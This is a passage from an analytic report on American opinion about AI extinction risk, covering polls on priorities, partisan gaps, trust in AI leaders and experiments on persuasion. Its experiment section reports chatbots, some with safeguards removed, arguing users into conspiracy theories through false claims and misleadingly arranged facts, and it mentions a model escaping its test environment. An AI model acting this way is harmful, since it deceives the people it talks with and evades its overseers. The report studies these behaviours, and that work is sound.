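The Argument also asked the voters it surveyed which issues mattered most to them, and only 6 percent put AI in their top two. While 27 percent of voters thought extinction from AI likely, 25 percent thought so but didn't rank AI that high. That leaves only about 2 percent who both expected extinction and gave AI priority, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected it. Among the remaining 73 percent of voters, about one in eighteen gave AI priority, or 4 percent of all voters. Rounding makes these fractions rough, but voters who expected extinction seem to have been hardly any more likely than others to rank AI as a top issue.

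The magazine's headline, that these voters "don't care", is too harsh. A question about voters' top two concerns doesn't distinguish a third concern from a thirtieth, and someone who can't pay the rent will name prices first, whatever they believe about the end of the world. Still, it is odd that the two fractions are nearly equal, and there are several ways to interpret this.

Careless or insincere answers probably inflate the totals, but they can't explain all of the reported concern. Some people gave contradictory answers in the Yahoo/YouGov poll, and one in ten Americans told YouGov that they were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes of extinction, including aliens. But concern about AI varies with age and experience, which it wouldn't do much if most answers were careless. In April 2023, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share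 among those 65 and over. There was no age difference for nuclear weapons, so the young weren't just ticking "concerned" more often. People who often used AI tools were more concerned about AI than those who never did, by 63 to 37 percent, while the two groups hardly differed on nuclear weapons. In late 2024, concern was 49 percent among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, against 36 percent overall. Frequent users are often young, so the differences by age and experience may partly be the same pattern.

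Resignation is another possibility. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who worried about self-driving trucks, also mentioned the film *Terminator* to the Associated Press and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). In *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?*, the commentator Oliver (2026) writes that some threats are so big that people act as if they weren't there, and describes seeing Londoners calmly reading their books. This is plausible for some people, but one interview and one writer's observations in London are weak evidence. People who had truly given up would see little point in regulation, yet 86 percent of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development. A resigned person might still say yes, since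 answering a pollster takes no effort.

The Argument's analysts, Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, think the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they don't see AI affecting their own lives. They point out that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries, with the exceptions of software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. YouGov's spring survey fits this reading. Sixty-one percent of Americans expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19 percent expected it to affect their own life a lot. Forty-six percent expected bad effects on society, and 28 percent expected bad effects on themselves. People who expect AI to cause extinction but not to affect their own lives probably see that extinction as distant or not quite real.

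Jain compares the situation to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that overturning it was unpopular, but they gave little indication of how badly Republicans would suffer once it happened. Yank-Jacobs worries that it will take a crisis to make AI matter to voters in the same way. The comparison only works for a crisis that voters survive, such as a serious accident.

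Distance seems the best of these explanations, with careless answers adding to the totals. If it is right, AI should have climbed the list of priorities after September 2026, when the danger was suddenly all over the news. The later polls show plenty of concern, but they don't really test this. In the Associated Press poll, eight in ten adults gave high importance to human control of AI, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Only about half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China. Human control thus ranks near the top among goals for AI policy, but respondents rated each goal separately and didn't have to say whether AI mattered more than health care or prices.

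CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that the public wants to slow development but not stop it. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters said that Congress and the Trump administration don't take the risks seriously enough. What people would give up is a better sign of how strongly they feel. In the Politico poll, 48 percent wanted to pause development because AI is already "good enough", and 31 percent wanted to continue for the benefits. The public split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind other countries. Many of the 63 percent who saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity were unwilling to take that risk.

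### The gap between liberals and conservatives

In 2023, fear of AI was about equally common on the left and the right. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that year, compared with 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives in 2026. If each group had about 300 people, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 points, so chance could easily explain the 3-point gap in 2023 but not the 17-point gap in 2026. Another YouGov poll from 2023 also found no real divide. In it, 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans said that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's news item.

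Trump's posts in September 2026, in which he called the warnings a hoax, are an obvious possible cause of the partisan gap. But the YouGov interviews could have taken place before or after the posts, since the comparison seems to have come out around September, judging by its place among YouGov's numbered articles. Other surveys suggest that a gap had already begun to open. By late March 2026, YouGov found that 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That question didn't name AI, but it's hard to think of another technology that would have divided the parties that spring.

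The political divide over extinction may be recent. A study by the website Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern about AI. The data are from October 2025, according to the technical report by Travis M. The measure combined 16 different worries, so a divide over extinction alone could have gone unnoticed. Taken at face value, these surveys suggest the divide began sometime in the winter of 2025–26, well before the president's posts.

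The president's posts also don't explain well which groups changed. Concern rose by 19 points among liberals between YouGov's two polls, while among conservatives it ended where it began. If the president had talked his supporters out of their fears, conservatives should have become less worried than they were in 2023. He may have stopped a rise instead. Overall concern was much lower in late 2024 than in 2023, so conservatives' concern may have fallen and recovered, and without the posts it might have kept rising as liberals' did. Two polls three years apart can't show whether this happened. They also don't show why liberals became more afraid, although opposition to a president who resists regulating AI could have contributed.

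After the posts, the size of the partisan gap depended on the question. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, as did 60 percent of Trump voters, even though Trump calls such a catastrophe a hoax. The two groups were equally likely to call destruction almost certain. The gap was larger in an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In the Associated Press poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Republicans and Democrats seem to disagree less about whether AI could destroy humanity than about how alarmed to be and whether to slow down.

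## Distrust of institutions and belief in their warnings

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, yet most share the fear, voiced by some of those leaders, that AI could threaten human survival. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent with no trust at all, while only 3 percent trusted them a lot. In the same survey, 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. This combination is surprising because people usually take a warning less seriously when they distrust whoever gives it.

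Many people agree with the leaders that AI is dangerous but have a different danger in mind. The survey followed warnings about rogue AI agents, but more respondents worried mainly about people misusing AI than about rogue AI. The leaders' recent warnings may not have caused the public's fear of AI, since nearly half of Americans were already concerned about extinction from AI in 2023.

### How many people hold both views

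The two Quinnipiac figures add up to 147 percent, so at least 47 percent of respondents must both distrust the leaders and be concerned about survival. The overlap can't exceed 73 percent, the smaller of the two figures. If the two views were independent, the overlap would be about 54 percent (0.73 × 0.74).

Any overlap between 47 and 73 percent fits the published totals. The table shows three possibilities for a group of 100 people, of whom 74 distrust the leaders. The other 26 trust them, except for a couple who have no opinion.

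| How distrust and concern are related | Concerned among the 74 who distrust | Concerned among the other 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust goes with less concern, as far as the totals allow | 47 (64%) | 26 (100%) |
| No relation | 54 (73%) | 19 (73%) |
| Distrust goes with more concern, as far as the totals allow | 73 (99%) | 0 (0%) |

Even with the smallest possible overlap, nearly two-thirds of the people who distrust the leaders are concerned, so distrust doesn't stop most of them from worrying. But the totals don't show whether distrustful people are more or less concerned than everyone else. The correlation between distrust and concern could be anywhere from −.36 to +.97. The 45 percent with no trust at all and the 38 percent who were "very" concerned could even be entirely different people, since the two groups add up to less than 100 percent.

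Measuring the true overlap takes a cross-tabulation, a table that gives the answers to one question separately for each answer to another. The closest published tables compare views of AI with trust in science or with opinions on regulation, not with trust in AI leaders. A better comparison is possible with the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults, which covered both trust in AI companies and the perceived risks of AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses these answers to predict support for slowing AI development or banning some kinds of AI. The data are public, so anyone could also check whether the people who trust the companies least are the most afraid.

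### Three ways distrust could affect fear

Distrust could lead people to discount the warning, because they may see talk of extinction as one more exaggeration that company leaders use to sell their products. If so, the people with the least trust should be the least afraid, and fear should fall when trust falls.

Distrust could also increase fear of superintelligence. A powerful machine is more frightening if the people in charge of it seem greedy or reckless. If so, the least trusting people would be the most afraid, and they would worry especially about what humans will do with AI.

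People may instead judge the danger of superintelligence from films, news of accidents or their own use of chatbots, and pay little attention to who is warning them. If so, trust in institutions should be a weak predictor of fear, and factors such as age and experience with AI should be stronger ones.

All three could be true of different people. Someone who thinks the leaders are lying has a reason to dismiss the warning, while someone who thinks they are honest but careless has a reason to believe it and be more afraid. Both would say they have little trust, so Quinnipiac's question doesn't distinguish between them.

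Fear could also cause distrust. If company leaders say that their technology might kill everyone and then keep building it, anyone who believes them has a good reason to distrust them. Distrust and fear would then be correlated, as they would be if distrust caused fear, and researchers couldn't tell the two explanations apart from a single survey. It would also not be very puzzling that people believe warnings from companies they distrust, because such a warning is also a confession, and people often believe a confession from someone they wouldn't otherwise trust.

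### Trust in the companies

In Politico's September poll, 26 percent thought AI leaders were warning of existential risks as a marketing stunt, Landymore reports. That is far fewer than the 74 percent who distrusted the leaders in the other poll. If the two samples are comparable, at least 48 percent of people distrust the leaders but don't think the warnings are a stunt, which is about two-thirds of those who distrust them.

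The figure doesn't fully support Landymore's conclusion that "the public is buying what AI leaders are saying". People who reject the "marketing stunt" description may still think that the leaders are sincere but wrong, or may have no opinion. Some people who suspect a stunt also don't dismiss the risk. Only 22 percent in the same poll saw a very small risk or none, so at least 4 percent called the warnings a stunt without saying the risk was that small.

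Trends over time point away from discounting. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a yearly survey with Bentley University, found that 27 percent trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. Over the same year, the share who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 percent. The changes were larger among adults under 30:

| Adults aged 18 to 29 | 2025 | 2026 |
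|---|---|---|
| Trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly | 30% | 20% |
| Don't trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly | 29% | 41% |
| Think AI does more harm than good | 36% | 47% |
| Expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs | 62% | 75% |

Young people's view of AI got worse as their trust fell. This is what one would expect if distrust increases fear, whereas their view should have improved if they had discounted the companies' warnings. The last row suggests another explanation. People who expect AI to take the jobs they were hoping for may come to distrust businesses and dislike AI at the same time, without either opinion causing the other. Thinking that AI does more harm than good is also a much milder view than fearing extinction.

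Differences between political parties seem to support the idea that distrust increases fear of AI. Republicans are the political group most likely to trust businesses with AI, at 35 percent. Far fewer Republicans than Democrats also called the risks of AI very serious in YouGov's September poll for The Economist.

But the timing makes it hard to see how trust in business could have produced the gap between the parties. In 2025, Republicans already trusted business most, at 41 percent, yet they saw about as much risk from AI as Democrats did. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), an online survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, found that 47 percent of Republicans and 49 percent of Democrats gave AI one of the two highest ratings for risk to society. By 2026, trust had fallen more among Republicans than in any other political group, which should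 have made them relatively more fearful. Instead, a large gap opened, with Democrats more fearful. The surveys asked about risk in different ways, but something else must have separated the parties, even if distrustful people within each party are more afraid than trusting ones.

### Trust in scientists

Eom and colleagues also published a cross-tabulation of AI attitudes by what they call the cultural authority of science. This measure combines trust in science as a source of knowledge, willingness to give scientists a role in public decisions, and confidence that science and technology benefit society. They divided respondents into low, moderate and high groups:

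| Authority of science | See high risk to society from AI | See high benefit to society from AI | Support AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 53% | 18% | 50% |
| Moderate | 44% | 22% | 59% |
| High | 48% | 37% | 75% |

People with high trust in science were twice as likely as those with low trust to expect large benefits from AI, but nearly as likely to see a high risk. If the three trust groups were about equal in size, the margin of error for a difference between two of them would be about 5 points. The low-trust group was more likely than either of the others to see a high risk, but only its difference from the moderate group exceeds that margin. There may be a weak link between distrust and fear, but fear doesn't fall steadily as trust rises. This mostly supports the idea that people judge the danger separately from their trust in science, which seems to influence how much good they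 expect from AI more than how much harm.

Part of this contrast comes from the measure itself, which includes confidence that technology benefits society. People who score high on it would naturally expect more benefits from AI. The small difference in perceived risk is more notable, because general optimism about technology should have lowered perceived risk. Using another large survey of US adults, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) did find that concern about particular effects of AI was associated with general trust in science, as well as with gender, experience with chatbots, and whether people preferred caution to unrestricted innovation.

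Trust in AI scientists is lower than trust in scientists generally. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* (Walter, Ophir et al., 2025) used a probability panel of US adults from 2023 to 2025 to compare AI scientists with climate scientists and with scientists in general. Respondents rated each group on credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society, and they rated AI scientists worst overall. The difference came mainly from the perception that AI science causes unintended consequences, which was one part of the prudence rating.

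This matters for the puzzle because a reputation for imprudence doesn't make a warning less believable. Climate scientists warn of a danger that other people create, so anyone who distrusts them has a reason to doubt the danger. But AI scientists help create the danger they warn of, so someone who thinks they are careless already accepts part of the warning. If people distrust company leaders for similar reasons, that would explain why so many distrust the leaders and are still afraid. Quinnipiac didn't ask why people distrusted the leaders, though, and people may doubt executives' honesty more than scientists'.

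Walter and colleagues also found that political ideology and media habits predicted views of climate science much better than views of AI science. In those years, liberals and conservatives did not yet have established positions on AI scientists, as they have long had on climate scientists. The data end in 2025, before the partisan gap over AI's risks grew so large, so this may have changed.

### Conspiracy mentality and attitudes to AI

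Distrust of AI leaders may be part of a more general suspicion of powerful groups. In a survey of 298 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, *Attitudes towards AI* (Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2024) found that people with a stronger conspiracy mentality tended to have a more negative attitude to AI. In a sample of that size, a correlation of only about .11 would be statistically significant, so the finding doesn't imply a strong link.

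The questionnaire also measures general attitudes to AI, not just fear of it. Its 12 items cover people's thoughts, feelings and behaviour towards AI, and the answers form a single score from negative to positive. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone may therefore get the same low score as someone who finds chatbots useless and annoying. The result suggests that people who suspect plots tend to dislike AI, but it doesn't show that they expect superintelligence soon or fear extinction more than others do.

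A year later, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), in *Suspicious of AI?*, knew of no other study that had related conspiracy mentality to attitudes to AI. They measured belief in conspiracy theories about AI itself. In their first study, 300 people rated ten statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Five statements described humans using AI for harmful ends, such as governments and corporations constantly monitoring individuals. The other five described AI itself plotting against people, for example by collecting information to control humanity. The average rating was 3.17, below the midpoint of 4, so participants on average leaned towards disagreeing.

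The correlations between these beliefs and other views of AI bear on the distinction between expecting superintelligence, fearing it and seeing a plot:

| View of AI | Correlation with AI conspiracy beliefs |
|---|---|
| AI is a threat to society | .63 |
| AI is a threat to me | .59 |
| AI makes me feel powerless | .53 |
| AI can operate without human help | .32 |
| AI solves problems better than humans | .09 |
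| AI's decisions are easy to understand | .00 |
| AI's interests match those of humans | −.19 |

Belief in conspiracy theories was closely associated with seeing AI as a threat, but almost unrelated to thinking that AI is intelligent (.09, which could easily be chance). The questions were about AI in general and gave no dates, so they don't measure whether people expect superintelligence soon. Still, the results suggest that conspiracy theories about AI appeal to people who are afraid of it, whether or not they think it is intelligent.

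A correlation of .63 means that the two measures share about 40 percent of their variation (0.63²), far more than the 2 to 3 percent that each kind of psychological motive explained in the studies pooled by Biddlestone and colleagues. But the two measures overlap in content, so some of the correlation must come from asking about nearly the same worry twice. Someone who agrees that AI collects information in order to control humanity has more or less said that AI is a threat to society. People can also agree with the statement about constant monitoring because they know about mass surveillance that really happened.

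Half the statements also don't describe conspiracy theories in the sense used here, because the plotter is a machine and not a group of powerful people. They are closer to descriptions of misalignment, which many AI researchers take seriously. Zhao and colleagues combined the two kinds of statement because the answers were strongly correlated (.78). A person could fear misaligned AI and still trust the companies, or distrust the companies and think of AI as a harmless tool, but few people in this sample seem to have held either combination of views.

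General suspicion could explain some of the overlap between distrust of AI leaders and fear of AI, because a person who expects the worst of powerful groups may also expect it of powerful machines. But it can't explain most of the overlap. At least 47 percent of Americans both distrust the leaders and worry about survival, while the typical participant in the study by Zhao and colleagues leaned against the conspiracy statements.

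### Trust in governments

Americans also have little confidence in either party to manage AI, Fortune reported in October 2026. But most voters want the government to write new regulations, according to Political Wire.

In the summer of 2026, 68 percent of US adults said that the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 percent said it had done too much, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. Even among Republicans, 58 percent said "too little". On AI, most people seem to complain that the government does too little, although distrust of government often goes with wanting less of it.

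The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports on the centre's spring survey of 1,330 adults. Among those who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country, 83 percent said that the government had done too little about it, compared with 43 percent of those who expected a very positive impact. This fits the idea that distrust increases fear, because a dangerous technology is more worrying if nobody is supervising it. But people who already think AI is dangerous will also want more regulation, even if they trust the government.

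Trust in government to regulate AI varies widely between countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in the spring of 2025. Only 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed and far below the average of 54 percent. Japan (32 percent), Hungary (33 percent) and Great Britain (39 percent) were also near the bottom. Southeast Asian countries had the highest shares: 81 percent in Singapore, 76 percent in Indonesia, 73 percent in Malaysia and 70 percent in Thailand.

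The same four Southeast Asian countries are among the most optimistic about AI, with more people excited than nervous about products that use it. More than 80 percent of people in each country expect AI to profoundly change their lives within three to five years, so low expectations don't explain their calm. North Americans and Europeans generally report less excitement and more nervousness. Across these countries, trust goes with optimism, as one would expect if distrust feeds fear.

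Singapore and the United States differ in many other ways, however, and any of these differences could affect both trust and optimism. People who have seen new technology make their country richer may think well of both the technology and the government. Online surveys in emerging economies also tend to reach younger, more urban and better-educated people, as Stanford HAI cautions about another survey in the report. And Ipsos asked about excitement and nervousness over everyday products, not about human survival.

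Japan and India don't fit well with the pattern of low trust in government accompanying pessimism about AI. Japanese respondents trusted their government on AI about as little as Americans did, but more than 60 percent of them expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. In the United States, 67 percent expected it to eliminate jobs. In India, 65 percent trusted the government to regulate AI, but nervousness about AI rose by 14 points in a year, more than in any other country.

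Even the American figure depends on the wording of the question. In a Pew Research Center survey from the same spring, 44 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent didn't. That is 13 points more trust than in the Ipsos survey, which asked about regulating AI "responsibly". The wording may matter because competence and honesty are different, and a person can believe that the government is able to control AI companies but doubt that it will use that power well. The 13-point gap is also larger than the gap between Americans and the French in the Ipsos survey, so small differences between countries shouldn't count for much.

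## Experiments on what changes people's beliefs

An experiment can test what causes a belief, which a single survey cannot. Researchers randomly assign who sees a message, so beforehand the groups differ only by chance in age, politics, trust and every other trait, measured or not. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the message caused the difference.

The margin of error for the difference between two groups' average ratings is about 1.96 × *s* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂), where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread around the average. With a standard deviation of 25 on a scale from 0 to 100 and 500 people in each group, the margin is about 3 points.

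In a March 2026 survey at Harvard, people who attended a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answered the same questions before and after it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that afterwards, the 89 people who completed both surveys gave a median 70 percent chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. Ninety-six percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. But people who chose to attend such a talk were probably worried already. Comparing each person's two answers helps, though unimpressed people may have left before the second survey. A better test would admit half the applicants at random and survey all of them.

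Random assignment doesn't make a sample representative. Most of the experiments below used paid volunteers from online panels, and most measured beliefs within minutes.

### Reading warnings about AI

Critics say that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does, such as spreading bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants saw five headlines about existential risk, each with a short opening text. Others saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics.

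The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, which is 6 or 7 percent of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, the increase was only about 3 percent of the range, and it could have been due to chance once the researchers accounted for the number of tests they had run.

The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. The best evidence that they distract people from present harms came from the second experiment, where ratings of how much those harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the third found no such drop. People also continued to rate present harms as more likely than catastrophe, so they seem to add the new worry to the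 old ones without ranking it above them.

Hoes and Gilardi did not check whether the effect lasted. Their list of outcomes also includes "conspiracies", the one most relevant to this report, but the article gives no result for it. The data are public, so other researchers could look for one.

Three experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that warnings about rogue AI could feed conspiracy theories. Participants read about a fictional AI system in a shopping or banking app. The researchers varied whether the system needed input from users and whether it served the users' interests or the company's. Participants then rated statements such as one that governments or corporations use the app to collect personal information and control society. The table shows how much each description raised agreement on a seven-point scale:

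| Experiment | AI acts on its own | AI serves the company |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping app, 400 Americans | +0.91 | +0.64 |
| Banking chatbot, 400 Americans | +0.54 | +0.50 |
| Shopping app, 400 Americans and 397 Chinese | +0.70 | +0.75 |

Average agreement stayed below the midpoint of the scale under every description. Part of the effect may also be ordinary inference, since someone who has just read that an app serves its developers has a reason to suspect them. Still, a warning about rogue AI describes a system that acts on its own and that a company built for profit, so it might make people more likely to suspect a plot even if it is sincere and never mentions one.

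Who gives the warning could also matter. Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Zhao and colleagues varied the messenger's financial interest, but an experiment could do so by showing everyone Coxon's post and telling a random half that he gave up his shares. The closest evidence comes from *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, an experiment with 955 people in which a chatbot's arguments against conspiracy theories still worked when participants thought they came from a human expert. The arguments may matter more than the messenger, but an expert with no financial stake differs from an executive who sells the product.

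Telling people that experts agree is another common strategy. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific agreement indirectly increased support for AI research. The messages raised perceived agreement, which was associated with more favourable beliefs and more hope, and these were associated with more support. The later steps are less certain than the first because the researchers randomly assigned the messages but couldn't assign people's beliefs or hope. When Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) gave 1,048 people a news article or short statement about the scientific consensus on climate change, perceived agreement rose but other attitudes to climate change didn't.

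A consensus message may also work less well for AI than for climate. In a survey experiment with 2,545 people, *Learning from and about scientists* found that the scientists' perceived credibility, especially their perceived skill, explained up to about 40 percent of the effect of a climate consensus message. Americans rate AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists, and there is no consensus on when superintelligence will arrive.

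Campaigners have tested which warnings appeal to people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a test with 1,063 respondents, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems, then discussing the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and ending with catastrophe. This advice comes from focus groups, which can show what people like to hear but not whether it changes their beliefs.

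### Chatbots that argue for and against conspiracy theories

A conversation with a chatbot can change beliefs much more than a few headlines can. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), a chatbot talked with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. It argued against each person's own theory or, in the control group, discussed an unrelated topic. According to The Star's *Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their* (2024), belief fell by 21 percent on average after the arguments and by 1 percent in the control group. The effect was still there two months later.

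Across this line of experiments, relevant facts and evidence seem to matter most in changing people's beliefs. In one condition of *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without evidence or reasoning. One person's belief that the government is hiding the truth about UFOs still fell from 85 to 10 out of 100 after the chatbot compared such stories to childhood tales of hidden treasure, but a single conversation is a poor guide to what works on average.

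If a chatbot can talk people out of a conspiracy theory, it might also talk them into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested both in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75. They then randomly assigned each one to a chatbot that argued for the theory or to one that argued against it. The first three experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o:

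| Chatbot | People | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

The first two versions raised belief about as much as they lowered it. The 13.6-point rise equals 1.19 standard deviations, which would normally be a very large effect, but the figure is inflated because excluding everyone with a firm view reduced the standard deviation to about 11 points. Large changes of mind were more common when the chatbot argued against a theory. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points toward the chatbot's position when it argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it.

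The accuracy instruction left the fall in belief nearly unchanged but cut the rise by about two-thirds, for two reasons. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it should have argued for the theory, the chatbot didn't do so. It often began to lay out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points in these conversations. In the others, it did argue for the theory, but its effect was only 64 percent as large as without the instruction. The remaining effect came mostly from true statements that the chatbot selected or arranged to mislead. This is harder to police than lying, because a fact-checker would find little to correct.

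The fourth experiment used four newer models with their normal safeguards and gave them permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the conspiracy theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, which lowered belief by 14 points. All four companies have since moved to newer models, so the ranking is out of date. But the result shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists such instructions, which three of the four companies had not done in early 2026.

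Correction worked well when it came immediately. After the chatbot without safeguards had argued for a theory, the researchers told people that it had probably misled them. A second chatbot then read the whole conversation and rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19 points, ending about 6 points lower than before the experiment. Few people who are misled online get a correction like this, because they would have to learn that they had been deceived and then talk to someone who knew exactly what they had been told. The researchers also didn't check whether the correction lasted.

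People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions. Each standard deviation of trust widened the gap between the effects of arguing for and against by 5.4 points, while frequent use of AI narrowed it by 4.2. Political views made no reliable difference. People didn't lose trust in the chatbot when it misled them. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the chatbot argued for a theory and by 0.37 after it argued against one. An analysis of all four experiments found a small difference in the other direction, so misleading people doesn't reliably produce extra trust, but they don't seem to notice that they are being misled.

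The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post about their theory, before and after the conversation, and to rate how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. Arguing for the theory had much less effect on what people were willing to post. Claude and Grok raised belief by more than 20 points, but the share willing to post in support rose by less than 9, a change that could have been due to chance. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can hurt their reputation. That seems plausible for people who are only half convinced. But the posts in the experiment had no audience, while real posts can also win attention and approval.

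### Seeing the same claim many times

Repeating a statement often makes it seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Influence campaigns exploit it by posting the same text from many accounts, but readers may recognise the copies and become suspicious. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested whether using AI to reword each copy could solve this problem.

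An experiment with 1,200 Americans used posts from two old campaigns, one claiming that Democrats stole the 2020 election and one making false claims about COVID-19. One group saw identical copies of the posts, another saw versions reworded by ChatGPT, and a control group saw other posts. In the first two groups, seven of the ten posts on a page repeated the campaign's message. Everyone then rated how true the claims were and estimated how many people agreed with them.

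The reworded posts did not significantly raise belief. The largest change was 0.13 points on a six-point scale, for the exact claim people had just read. Perceived consensus rose by 1.7 points compared with the control group, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.2 to 3.2. Identical copies raised it by 1.2 points, which could have been chance.

The difference in effect between reworded posts and identical copies was only 0.5 points, well within what chance could produce, so it doesn't show that rewording works better than copying. Reworded posts didn't make people more willing to share, and identical copies made them slightly less willing, perhaps because the repetition was annoying or obvious.

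The reworded posts raised belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats. Dash and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the result was barely statistically significant, so it needs to be replicated. Republicans also believed these claims much more to begin with, so the effect may depend on whether a claim already seems plausible to someone. The people receptive to claims about AI could be a quite different group.

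The lack of an overall effect is not strong evidence that repetition is harmless. People saw the posts once, in a single sitting, and most had probably made up their minds about the election and COVID-19 years earlier. A new claim about AI that appears every day for a month might have a larger effect. The rise in perceived consensus could also matter, because someone who thinks a theory is popular may be less embarrassed to repeat it.

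### How far the results apply to theories about AI

The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Zhao and colleagues, like the 2026 consensus experiments, used claims about AI. The chatbot and repetition experiments tested other beliefs, including theories about the moon landing, the Kennedy assassination and the attacks of 11 September 2001. No experiment described here tried to change whether people believe that a laboratory is hiding a superintelligence.

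There is some reason to expect similar results. In the four experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, the gap between the effects of arguing for and against a conspiracy theory ranged from 18 points for a cover-up at Area 51, a US military base, to 39 for the theory that the 11 September attacks were an inside job. Even the smallest gap was substantial. In research published by the ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, chatbots also reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories, which can be closely tied to a person's identity.

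Conspiracy theories about AI news are often new, however, so there may be few facts to use against them. Bence Bago and Jean-François Bonnefon raised this concern about the 2024 study, NZ Herald reported. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested it after two shootings in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They recruited 472 people who believed conspiracy theories about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, within days of the shooting, and 1,042 who believed them about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The Trump shooting is a useful comparison for claims that AI warnings are a psyop, because within a week half of Americans had heard the claim that it was staged, though only 11 percent believed it.

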